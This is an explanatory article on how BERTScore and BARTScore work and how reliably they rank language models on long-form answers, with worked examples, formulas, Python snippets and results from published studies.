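# Choosing between BERTScore and BARTScore to rank language models on long-form answers

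## What it means to rank models with a text metric

BERTScore and BARTScore are automatic metrics that score a language model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer, usually one that an expert has written or checked. Evaluators use the scores mostly to rank models, since having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. BERTScore appeared in 2019 and BARTScore in 2021, so both are old for the field, but they are still in use. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) reports both for assistants that help engineers with chip-design software, and *DiffScore* (2026) proposes a new metric and compares it mainly with BARTScore.

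### From questions to an order of models

An evaluator starts with a set of questions and a reference answer for each. Every model under comparison (a ranked model) answers every question, and each of its outputs is a candidate answer. The metric scores each candidate against the reference for the same question. The evaluator then averages each model's scores over all the questions and sorts the models by their averages. If $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on question $j$, and there are $M$ questions, model $i$ receives

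$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}$$

and the ranking is the order of these averages. The sets involved can be small. In the six evaluation sets that Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, between 5 and 16 systems each responded to between 60 and 376 inputs.

When a question has several reference answers, the usual practice is to compare the candidate answer with each one and keep the highest score, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does in a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review. With metrics that count shared words, one can either average a score per text or pool the counts over the whole test set. According to *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024), pooling gives long texts too much weight, and averaging agrees better with human judgement.

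BERTScore and BARTScore each use a neural network as a scoring model, which can be far weaker than the models it helps to rank. *Beyond Imitation*, for instance, computes BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, a network from 2019.

Suppose a country's tax law exempts small traders from registering for sales tax, and three models answer the question "Must a trader register for sales tax?" The reference answer is "A trader with yearly turnover below 40,000 need not register for sales tax unless she sells abroad."

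- Answer A: "Unless you export, you can stay unregistered for sales tax while your annual sales are under 40,000."
- Answer B: "A trader with yearly turnover below 90,000 need not register for sales tax unless she sells abroad."
- Answer C: "Whether a trader has to register for sales tax depends on her turnover and on where she sells. If her turnover over the year stays below 40,000 and she sells only within the country, she need not register. Once she sells abroad, the exemption no longer applies, whatever her turnover."

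Answer A is a correct paraphrase. Answer B copies the reference but changes 40,000 to 90,000, so a trader with a turnover of 60,000 who relied on it would wrongly stay unregistered. Answer C is correct and about three times as long as the reference. A tax adviser would accept A and C and reject B, so a useful metric for ranking models on tax questions should score A and C above B.

### From shared words to embeddings and likelihoods

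The older metrics do the opposite. BLEU (2002), designed for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), designed for summarization, both count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. Answer B shares 16 of its 17 words with the reference, and Answer A shares 5 of 17. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) opens with a similar example, in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, so "imported" can match "foreign". BARTScore replaces matching with the average log-probability that BART, a network trained to restore damaged text, assigns to one text after reading the other. Many evaluators have since moved to LLM judges, which are language models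 prompted to grade answers.

Embeddings raise Answer A's score, but it is much less clear whether they lower Answer B's enough. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of these metrics, warns that embedding-based scores can mislead when a text has the reference's structure but the wrong facts, and that a sentence and its negation may get similar representations.

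### Why long answers are harder

The reference answer to a short factual question may be a single name. In *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, most reference answers are short noun phrases, averaging about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak. Counting shared letters or words works well for such answers because a name either matches or doesn't.

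Long answers take away that advantage in two ways. First, there are very many good ways to write one, and the reference is only one of them. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) stresses this limitation. Second, a long answer makes many claims. An answer of 300 words on sales tax might state a threshold, an exception, a filing deadline and a penalty. A false threshold alters one or two tokens among several hundred, so any score that averages over tokens will barely move. Length also makes it harder to say how well an answer matches the reference, as Answer C shows on a small scale. It contains 14 of the reference's 17 words, but they make up only 14 of its own 50, so whether the match looks good or poor depends on which text's length one divides by.

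Human readers also find long answers hard to judge. Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain why, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Law had only one expert, so the study gives no agreement figure for that field.

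### What the score is supposed to stand for

Part of the disagreement arises because "better" can mean several things. Correctness is whether the statements in an answer are true. Completeness is whether it covers everything the question calls for; an answer that gave the 40,000 threshold but left out sales abroad would be incomplete. Relevance is whether it keeps to the question. Preference is which answer a reader would rather have, which depends on the other three as well as style and length. Answer B is relevant and as complete as the reference, but incorrect.

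The qualities a preference reflects depend partly on who does the rating. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 written justifications from their experts and 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. The experts cited factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a layperson can judge. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions, but it gives a reason to distrust crowd preferences as evidence about answers on law or tax.

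Libovický and colleagues had two native speakers judge, yes or no, whether each answer was correct, true, relevant and coherent. An answer counted as correct if it was right in substance compared with the reference, even if it contained small false additions. It counted as true only if the whole answer was true, which is closer to correctness as defined above. The choice of criteria changes the results. LLaMA 3.3 70B, the strongest openly available model they tested, gave correct answers to 58.7% of the Czech questions asked in Czech, and answers that met all four criteria to 53.4%. Raters agreed less about relevance (0.70) than about truth (0.86).

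### Measuring agreement with people

To check a metric, researchers have people rate the answers it scored, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Three correlation coefficients are in common use, and each runs from −1, for exactly opposite scores, to 1, for perfect agreement.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots metric scores $x$ against human scores $z$:

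$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's is based on pairs of items. If the two sets of scores put $P$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, it equals $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$. Suppose a metric orders four models as people do, except that it swaps the top two. Five of the six pairs agree, so Kendall's coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. Pearson's depends on the size of the gaps between the scores.

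The same data can therefore show a stronger or weaker correlation depending on the coefficient. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story generation, compares BERTScore with an LLM judge over 32 configurations and reports a correlation of 0.54 by Pearson and 0.70 by Spearman. Researchers disagree about which coefficient to use. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses Kendall's because users want to know which of two systems is better. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) argues against rank coefficients because many systems are nearly tied, and these coefficients penalize a metric heavily for ordering near-ties differently. For that reason, the yearly metrics competition in machine translation moved to Pearson in 2014. However, one outlying system can distort Pearson. Kendall's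 is the easiest to interpret for judging a ranking because it translates directly into the share of system pairs in the right order.

### Answers and averages

The choice of what to correlate often matters more than the choice of coefficient. An answer-level correlation compares metric and human scores across individual answers. A model-level correlation (called "system-level" in many papers) compares each model's average metric score with its average human score. The table shows invented scores for four models, K to N, on three questions, with each model's mean in brackets.

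| Model | Human scores | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7, 4, 1 (4) | 64, 52, 64 (60) | 78, 66, 54 (66) |
| L | 5, 2, 8 (5) | 54, 66, 66 (62) | 64, 52, 76 (64) |
| M | 3, 9, 6 (6) | 68, 68, 56 (64) | 50, 74, 62 (62) |
| N | 10, 4, 7 (7) | 70, 70, 58 (66) | 72, 48, 60 (60) |
| Answer-level Pearson | | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Model-level Pearson | | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Metric X is nearly useless for judging a single answer, but it ranks the models exactly as people do because its errors cancel within each model. Metric Y's scores closely track human scores from answer to answer, but it ranks the models in reverse order. Each of its scores is four times the human score plus a fixed bonus for the model: 50 for K, 44 for L, 38 for M and 32 for N. Such a bonus could arise if a metric gave higher scores to a certain length or phrasing and one model usually wrote that way. Adding more questions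 would not correct Metric Y's ranking, because averaging removes random error but not a constant bias.

Published figures usually resemble those of Metric X. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports correlations for BLEU above 0.9 at model level and below 0.5 for single segments. For open-ended question answering, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) found an answer-level correlation of only 0.31 for ROUGE, which scored bad answers low but often scored good ones low too. Libovický and colleagues report 0.83 for one version of ROUGE at model level and 0.48 at answer level, but they used a different correlation coefficient at each level and only a handful of models.

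The label "answer-level" needs checking because it can refer to different calculations. Some papers pool all answers, as in the table, while others, such as *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), correlate the models' scores within each question and then average over questions. Metric X gets 0.15 with pooling and 0.13 with per-question averaging, but the two results can differ much more.

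Someone who wants a ranking should look at model-level correlation, but it is the least stable of the correlation measures. It has one data point per model, however many questions there are. Gao and colleagues randomly split the questions of each evaluation set into halves, ranked 32 metrics by their agreement with people on each half, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. The coefficient was 0.77 when they measured agreement with people by pooled answer-level Pearson correlation, and 0.49 when they used model-level Spearman correlation. So a second sample of questions could easily change which metric looks best at model level. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) met the same problem with texts generated from structured data, where only one model-level correlation between a metric and human ratings was statistically significant.

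High model-level correlations also depend a good deal on easy comparisons. Deutsch and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.77 between BERTScore and human judgments across 16 summarization systems that ranged widely in quality. When they kept only the fifth of system pairs with the closest BERTScores, the correlation fell to 0.42. That is about 24 pairs, too few for a precise estimate, and the task was news summarization. But the drop is large, and it affects the comparisons people most often use a metric for, those between models of similar quality.

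## How to compute BERTScore on long answers

BERTScore matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities. Zhang and colleagues built and tested it on single sentences. It will also return a plausible score for a 600-word answer, but the default settings may cut off the end of the answer, and the score is an average over hundreds of tokens.

### The algorithm

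The program takes one reference answer and one candidate answer and works through five steps.

1. A tokenizer splits both texts into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare words and figures break into pieces.
2. The scoring model is an encoder, a network that turns text into embeddings. It processes each text separately and produces one embedding per token, and "return" gets different ones in "tax return" and "return flight".
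3. For every pair of a reference token and a candidate token, the program computes the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. For each token, the program keeps only its highest similarity with any token of the other text. This is greedy matching.
5. Averaging these maxima over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging over the candidate's tokens gives precision. F1 combines the two.

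Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the embeddings of the reference $x$, which has $|x|$ tokens, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ those of the candidate $\hat{x}$. The program first scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity is simply the product $\mathbf{x}_i^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

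Recall measures how much of the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, and precision measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. F1 lies between the two, closer to the lower one.

Greedy matching lets several tokens match the same token, regardless of its position in the text. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a stricter method that matches the two texts as a whole to minimize the total distance between matched tokens. On translations into English, the stricter method did not agree consistently better with human ratings, so they kept greedy matching, which is simpler.

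### A worked example

The reference answer on sales tax contains the phrase "yearly turnover below 40,000", and Answer A, the correct paraphrase, has "annual sales are under 40,000". The similarities in the table are invented, and each word or figure counts as one token.

| Reference ↓ / Candidate → | annual | sales | are | under | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yearly | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
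| turnover | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| below | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 40,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Recall is the mean of the highest values in each row (0.92, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.96), which is 0.920. Precision is the mean of the highest values in each column (0.92, 0.86, 0.56, 0.94 and 0.96), which is 0.848. The word "are" has no close match, which lowers precision. F1 is 2 × 0.848 × 0.920 / (0.848 + 0.920), or 0.883.

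Answer B contains the incorrect phrase "yearly turnover below 90,000". Suppose the first three words match their copies in the reference at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, and "90,000" matches "40,000" at 0.92, since both are round sums of money in the same position. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.970, so this phrase scores almost 0.09 higher than the correct paraphrase.

### Settings that change the score

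Each layer of an encoder computes a new set of embeddings, and BERTScore uses those from one layer. For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from 2016. Middle layers did better than the last ones, so they chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the default for English, and layer 8 of 12 for the Chinese version of BERT. The latest release of their Python package, *bert-score 0.3.13* (2023), supports about 130 encoders. In it, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues recommend replacing RoBERTa-large with a version of DeBERTa, a later encoder whose scores agree better with human ratings of the same translations. Scores from different encoders are not comparable, so an evaluator who switches has to score every ranked model again.

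The default encoder also depends on the language. The package has separate encoders for Chinese, Turkish and scientific English. For other languages, it uses a multilingual BERT that covers 104 languages. Zhang and colleagues found the multilingual encoder less stable for languages with little training text. A model that scores 0.80 on English questions and 0.70 on Greek ones may therefore be equally good at both.

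By default every token counts equally, so "the" weighs as much as "exempt". An optional setting, inverse document frequency (idf), gives more weight to tokens that occur in few reference answers. With $M$ reference answers, of which $n_w$ contain token $w$, the weight is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = \log\frac{M+1}{n_w+1}$$

and the averages in $R$ and $P$ become weighted averages. A token that appears in every reference gets a weight of zero. Suppose there are 99 reference answers, "yearly", "turnover" and "below" each appear in 24 of them, and "40,000" appears in one. The three words get a weight of 1.39 and the figure 3.91. Answer A's recall rises from 0.920 to 0.933 and Answer B's falls from 0.970 to 0.954. The gap shrinks by more than half, but the wrong answer still wins. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a tokenizer often splits "40,000" into pieces, and a piece like "000" is common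 in tax answers.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, idf weighting clearly improved BERTScore on image captions but had mixed results on translations. They warn on the package's page that the weights become unreliable when there are few reference answers, which is common when experts write them.

Another option, baseline rescaling, deals with the narrow range of raw scores. In *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that accompanies the package, the developers report that scores from RoBERTa-large often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. To widen the range, they paired up random sentences, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs as a baseline, and replaced each score $s$ with

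$$\hat{s} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

After rescaling, an unrelated pair scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. On one set of German-to-English translations, the average fell from 0.9311 to 0.5758. An example on the package's page goes from 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. A raw score of 0.85 with this encoder is therefore only slightly better than a random sentence would get.

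Rescaling is linear, so it cannot change a ranking or a correlation. But it makes scores from different papers easy to misread, because the same answers may get 0.93 in a table of raw scores and 0.58 in a table of rescaled ones. The baselines also come from single sentences. Each token in a long answer has more tokens it could match, so two unrelated long answers would probably score above the baseline, and a rescaled score of 0.3 would suggest more similarity than there is.

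When there are several reference answers, the package scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score, so adding references can't lower a score. A long candidate that combines valid points from two references therefore gets credit for matching only one of them. Merging the references into one fuller answer avoids this but lowers the recall of short candidates.

The package prints a settings code with each result, for example "roberta-large_L17_no-idf", followed by the software versions. Zhang and colleagues ask users to report it, since versions alone can change the scores. In Python, the call is short:

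```python
from bert_score import score
P, R, F1 = score(candidates, references, lang="en",
                 rescale_with_baseline=True)
```

BERTScore's command-line version reads candidates and references from text files and pairs them line by line, so an answer with paragraph breaks would take up several lines and misalign every pair after it. Replacing line breaks with spaces prevents this. Repeated spaces should also be reduced to one, because RoBERTa's tokenizer turns them into extra tokens.

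### Answers longer than the encoder's limit

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens. Two of these mark the start and end of the text, which leaves 510, or somewhere under 400 English words. The package cuts longer texts to this length and scores what is left.

Truncation affects candidates and references differently. If a 900-token candidate answer spends its first 150 tokens restating the question, the score covers only 360 tokens of substance, and a false statement in the conclusion doesn't lower it. If the reference is too long and its last paragraph deals with penalties, a candidate that omits penalties doesn't lose recall, while one that covers them loses precision because those sentences have no counterpart in the truncated reference. A ranking on such data partly measures which models put their main points first.

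To detect a cut, the evaluator can count the tokens with the encoder's own tokenizer:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("roberta-large")
n = len(tok(answer, truncation=False)["input_ids"])  # above 512: cut
```

Evaluators should report, alongside the scores, the share of each model's answers and of the references that exceeds the encoder's length limit. They can also check for truncation in any software by adding an absurd sentence to the end of a long answer and scoring it again. If the score stays exactly the same, the sentence never reached the encoder.

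Lightning AI's *BERT Score* documents another implementation, which has a maximum length of 512 tokens and doesn't truncate by default, so it may handle the same long answer differently. The tokenizer settings for the recommended DeBERTa encoder set no maximum length, and according to a proposed fix on GitHub, this makes some software crash with an overflow error. The fix sets the limit to 512, so long answers would be truncated again.

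One way around the limit is to use an encoder that accepts longer texts. ModernBERT, which *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2025) introduced, takes up to 8,192 tokens, enough for almost any answer. PyPI's *Modern BERTScore for Fast Inference* reimplements BERTScore with two sizes of ModernBERT ready to use. According to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT large*, the training data was mainly English and code, so the encoder may do worse in other languages.

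The other way is to keep the original encoder and embed the texts passage by passage. The evaluator splits each text into passages of fewer than 510 tokens, preferably at paragraph breaks, and embeds each passage separately. The evaluator then stacks the candidate's passage embeddings, does the same for the reference, and computes one similarity matrix for the full texts. Steps 4 and 5 are unchanged. A candidate of 1,200 tokens and a reference of 800 produce 960,000 similarities, which a computer handles easily. The code of modern_bert_score has a function that accepts such matrices directly, though it treats the first and last row of each as markers and drops them.

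When an answer is embedded one passage at a time, a token's embedding doesn't reflect the other passages. If the first passage specifies an exemption and the third refers to it as "the exemption", the embeddings in the third passage won't reflect which exemption is meant. Overlapping the passages reduces this loss of context. Scoring the candidate's first passage against the reference's first, the second against the second, and so on is a shortcut to avoid, because two good answers rarely make their points in the same order, and a different order would lower the score as if it were an error.

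### The original tests

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on a 2018 machine translation competition with 149 systems across 14 language pairs. For whole systems, the Pearson correlation between BERTScore's F1 and human ratings was between 0.988 and 0.999 for six of the seven languages translated into English. For Turkish, which had five systems, it was 0.499, compared with 0.657 for BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words. For individual sentences, Kendall's coefficient ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 for BERTScore and from 0.15 to 0.42 for BLEU.

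They also ran a test much closer to choosing a model. They created artificial systems by picking each sentence at random from one of the real systems, drew 100 at a time, and checked whether BERTScore and the human ratings agreed on the best one. For translation into English, they agreed 82% of the time for German, 50% for Finnish and 14% for Turkish. BERTScore beat BLEU in all seven languages, but by at most a few points. For Finnish, BERTScore picked the wrong winner half the time despite a correlation above 0.99, although the 100 artificial systems were much closer in quality than the nine real ones.

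On image captions, BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 differed widely in how well they matched human judgments. People judged how often each of twelve systems from a 2015 captioning contest wrote captions at least as good as human ones. Recall correlated with these judgments at 0.89 (0.92 with idf weights), F1 at 0.32, precision at −0.11 and BLEU at −0.02. In a smaller test on shortened texts, recall correlated at 0.64 with whether a text kept its meaning, and precision correlated better than recall with its grammar (0.47 against 0.29). Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the most reliable choice for translation, where candidate and reference have similar lengths. Long answers often differ in length from their references, so an evaluator should report precision and recall as well.

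A last test used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.69 and BLEU 0.53, so BERTScore's embeddings carry some information about word order.

All these tests were on short texts, and none measured whether a statement was true.

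### What the score rewards and misses

BERTScore gives higher scores to texts that use the reference's words or close synonyms in similar contexts, which raises Answer A's score. Answer C, the correct long one, gets high recall because nearly everything in the reference has a counterpart in it, but its extra explanation lowers its precision. Answer B almost certainly scores above both.

Zhang and colleagues reported this weakness. They ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to the reference, once by human rating and once by BERTScore. One translation said "English" where the reference had "German language". People ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another said Tuesday instead of Monday, and people ranked it 413th and BERTScore 135th. BERTScore also made the opposite error. When a translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres and the reference had 5 ft 11 in, people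 ranked it 124th and BERTScore 551st. An answer on tax that converts a yearly threshold into a monthly one could lose points the same way.

BERTScore handles numbers poorly because of how encoders represent them. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, uses the example of revenue that rose by 3.56%, 4% or 40%. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single embedding represents the quantity. Greedy matching pairs "4" in one text with "40" in the other at a high similarity because they share a digit, although one is ten times the other.

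The remaining penalty then shrinks as the answer gets longer. In the worked example, the false threshold lowered one token's similarity from perhaps 0.99 to 0.92. In answers of 300 tokens, that lowers the score by 0.07/300, or about 0.0002. Dropping the "not" from "need not register" lowers it more, because the reference's "not" loses its match. If its best similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.60, recall drops by 0.0013. But a long answer usually contains another "not" somewhere, and greedy matching will pair the reference's "not" with that one, so this penalty mostly disappears too.

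*MedMeta* (2026) shows the effect on whole answers. In this benchmark, models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier medical studies. They received the right evidence in one condition and negated evidence in another. The negated evidence led them to false conclusions. Across the six model configurations, the average BERTScore F1 ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the right evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. Four configurations scored slightly higher with the negated evidence, one scored the same and one scored lower, and all the differences were within about one standard error.

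### How the scores bunch together

Most similarities are high whatever the answer says, so very different models get similar average scores. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested four models on questions from Greek school exams. Its Prot-Ex set has 221 public open-ended questions from entrance exams for selective schools, and its Pan-Ex set has 891 from the national university entrance exams. The paper scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, which compared each answer with the official solution and gave it a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The table shows the average scores in percent, along with accuracy on Pan-Ex's closed questions (multiple choice and true or false), which need no judge.

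| Model | Prot-Ex: BERTScore | Prot-Ex: LLM judge | Pan-Ex: BERTScore | Pan-Ex: LLM judge | Pan-Ex: closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 | 66.06 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 | 72.54 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 | 56.74 |
| Llama-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 | 49.48 |

All the BERTScore averages lie between 64 and 71. On Pan-Ex, the best and worst models differed by 45 points in the judge's scores and by 3 points in BERTScore. Based on the figures in the worked example, a 300-token answer would need well over a hundred false thresholds to change its score by 3 points.

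The narrow range didn't always distort the ranking. On Prot-Ex, BERTScore and the judge put the four models in the same order. On Pan-Ex, they ordered four of the six pairs of models differently, for a Kendall coefficient of −0.33. BERTScore ranked Qwen3-32B last and Llama-8B second, while the judge ranked Qwen3-32B first and Llama-8B last by a wide margin.

The judge is also a language model, from the same family as one of the ranked models, and it made mistakes. For example, it gave 0.25 to a wrong answer about an Ancient Greek pronoun. But Llama-8B also came last on the closed questions, where a program checks the chosen option. BERTScore's second place for Llama-8B is therefore very hard to defend, even without relying on the judge.

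Most of BERTScore's trouble on Pan-Ex came from a few subjects. It scored Qwen3-32B above Llama-8B in six of the ten, including mathematics and chemistry, but 6 to 9 points below it in Latin, Ancient Greek and biology. In Latin, the judge gave Qwen3-32B 66 and Llama-8B 33. Long explanations could cause this pattern by lowering precision when the official solution is a short phrase, but so could other differences in wording. Kyriazi and colleagues do not name their encoder, and a different one might have spread the scores more.

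One of their examples shows how a wrong answer can get credit from BERTScore. Two children have 27 candies between them, one gives some to the other, and the question is how many each had at first. The official answer is 21 and 6. Llama-8B answered 15 and 12, which is how many they had afterwards. The judge gave this 0 and BERTScore gave it 0.71. The official solution also works out the later amounts, so both wrong numbers appear in it, and greedy matching could pair each of them with an exact copy.

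## How to compute BARTScore on long answers

BARTScore averages log-probabilities, whereas BERTScore matches embeddings. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) proposed BARTScore for translations, summaries and short descriptions, and published code that takes a few lines to run. Applying it to long answers requires choosing which text BART reads and which version of BART to use, and checking that both texts fit within BART's length limit.

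### From token probabilities to a score

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model. Its encoder reads a whole text, and its decoder writes another text one token at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text the encoder read and the tokens so far. To compute BARTScore, the program feeds the decoder the tokens of an existing second text instead of generating new text, and records the probability of each token that actually comes next.

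Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the text that BART reads and $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ the text it predicts. The probability of the whole second text is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\mathbf{x})$$

This product shrinks with every token, so a 300-token answer would nearly always look less probable than a 30-token one. BARTScore takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and gives each token a weight $\omega_t$:

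$$\text{BARTScore}(\mathbf{x}\to\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\mathbf{x})$$

Yuan and colleagues weight all tokens equally. They tried idf weights and ignoring common words such as "the", but neither did better. In practice each token's weight is $1/m$. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the metric as a plain average, and the original code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum by the length of the predicted text.

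### Which text BART reads

Yuan and colleagues describe four uses, which differ in what BART reads and what it predicts.

| Use | BART reads | BART predicts | Suited to measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | source | candidate | consistency with the source, fluency |
| Precision | reference | candidate | how far the reference supports the candidate |
| Recall | candidate | reference | how much of the reference the candidate covers |
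| F score | each in turn | the other | overall overlap in meaning |

BARTScore's F score is the ordinary mean of precision and recall, while BERTScore's F1 lies closer to the lower of the two. Faithfulness scores a text given its source, which in summarization is the article. A question alone gives BART very little information, so faithfulness makes sense for long answers mainly when the ranked models also received documents to base their answers on. Otherwise the evaluator needs to use precision and recall.

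### A worked example

In the sales tax example, the reference contains "yearly turnover below 40,000". Given the reference, BART assigns a probability to each token of the matching phrases in Answer A (the correct paraphrase) and Answer B (the near-copy with the wrong threshold). The probabilities are invented, and each word or figure counts as one token.

| Answer A | Probability | Logarithm | Answer B | Probability | Logarithm |
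|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| annual | 0.05 | −3.00 | yearly | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| sales | 0.20 | −1.61 | turnover | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| are | 0.10 | −2.30 | below | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| under | 0.30 | −1.20 | 90,000 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | −0.22 | | | |
| **Average** | | **−1.67** | | | **−1.33** |

Scores closer to zero are better, so the wrong phrase scores higher. It would score lower if BART gave "90,000" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, because B's average would then drop to −1.91. In BERTScore, a false figure can only lower one similarity from about 1 to that of the next best match. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a false figure can lower BARTScore much more, at least in a short text.

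### Reading the scale

Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Answer A's −1.67 corresponds to 0.19, Answer B's −1.33 to 0.26, and a score of −4.126 to about 0.016. A few very improbable tokens pull a geometric mean down sharply, so Answer A's 0.19 is well below the ordinary mean of its five probabilities, 0.29.

Scores are negative because the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative. A score of zero would mean that BART gave every token a probability of 1. Scores have no lower limit, since a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. For rough comparison, a model that gave the same probability to each of the approximately 50,000 tokens in BART's vocabulary would score −10.8 on any text.

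A BARTScore can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored the same news summaries with two versions of BART. The average precision was −2.72 with a version fine-tuned on news summaries and −4.02 with one fine-tuned further on paraphrases. No fixed correction converts one scale into the other, because the paraphrase version sometimes gives the higher score. In an example on a copy of the project's page, *This is the Repo for the paper*, it scores −2.34 against −2.51 for predicting "This is fun." from "This is interesting."

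Scores from different question sets aren't comparable, because some references are harder to predict than others. The difference between two models on the same questions is easier to interpret. If one model scores 0.1 higher, its average token probability is about 10% higher, whatever the other model's score.

### Choosing a version of BART and a prompt

Yuan and colleagues tested three versions, or checkpoints, of BART. The first is the plain model. The second, the default in their code, is fine-tuned on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They made the third by training the second further on 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a collection of paraphrases, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards.

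The paraphrase version suits comparisons with a reference answer, since a good answer should mean the same as the reference in different words. It did best on translation, where BART compares a candidate with a reference. The news version did better at checking summaries against their articles. On 373 pairs of sentences, each with one faithful to its source and one not, it scored the faithful sentence higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the paraphrase version.

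An evaluator can also replace BART with a newer model. In the original tests, T5 and PEGASUS, two other models of the same period, did no better than BART. In *ContrastScore*, Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025) tried Llama models of three sizes on translations from 2023. When the models were given a reference translation, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.521 for the smallest model and 0.536 for the largest, which has eight times as many parameters. Subtracting part of a smaller model's token probabilities from those of the largest raised the correlation to 0.560.

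A scoring model can also be biased towards text from itself or related models. He et al. used two sizes of BART and two of T5 both to write news summaries and to score them for faithfulness. Each model gave its own summaries the highest average score. The bias was weaker when the scoring model compared summaries with references. Few current models are based on BART, but the same problem could arise if someone used a Llama model to rank other Llama models.

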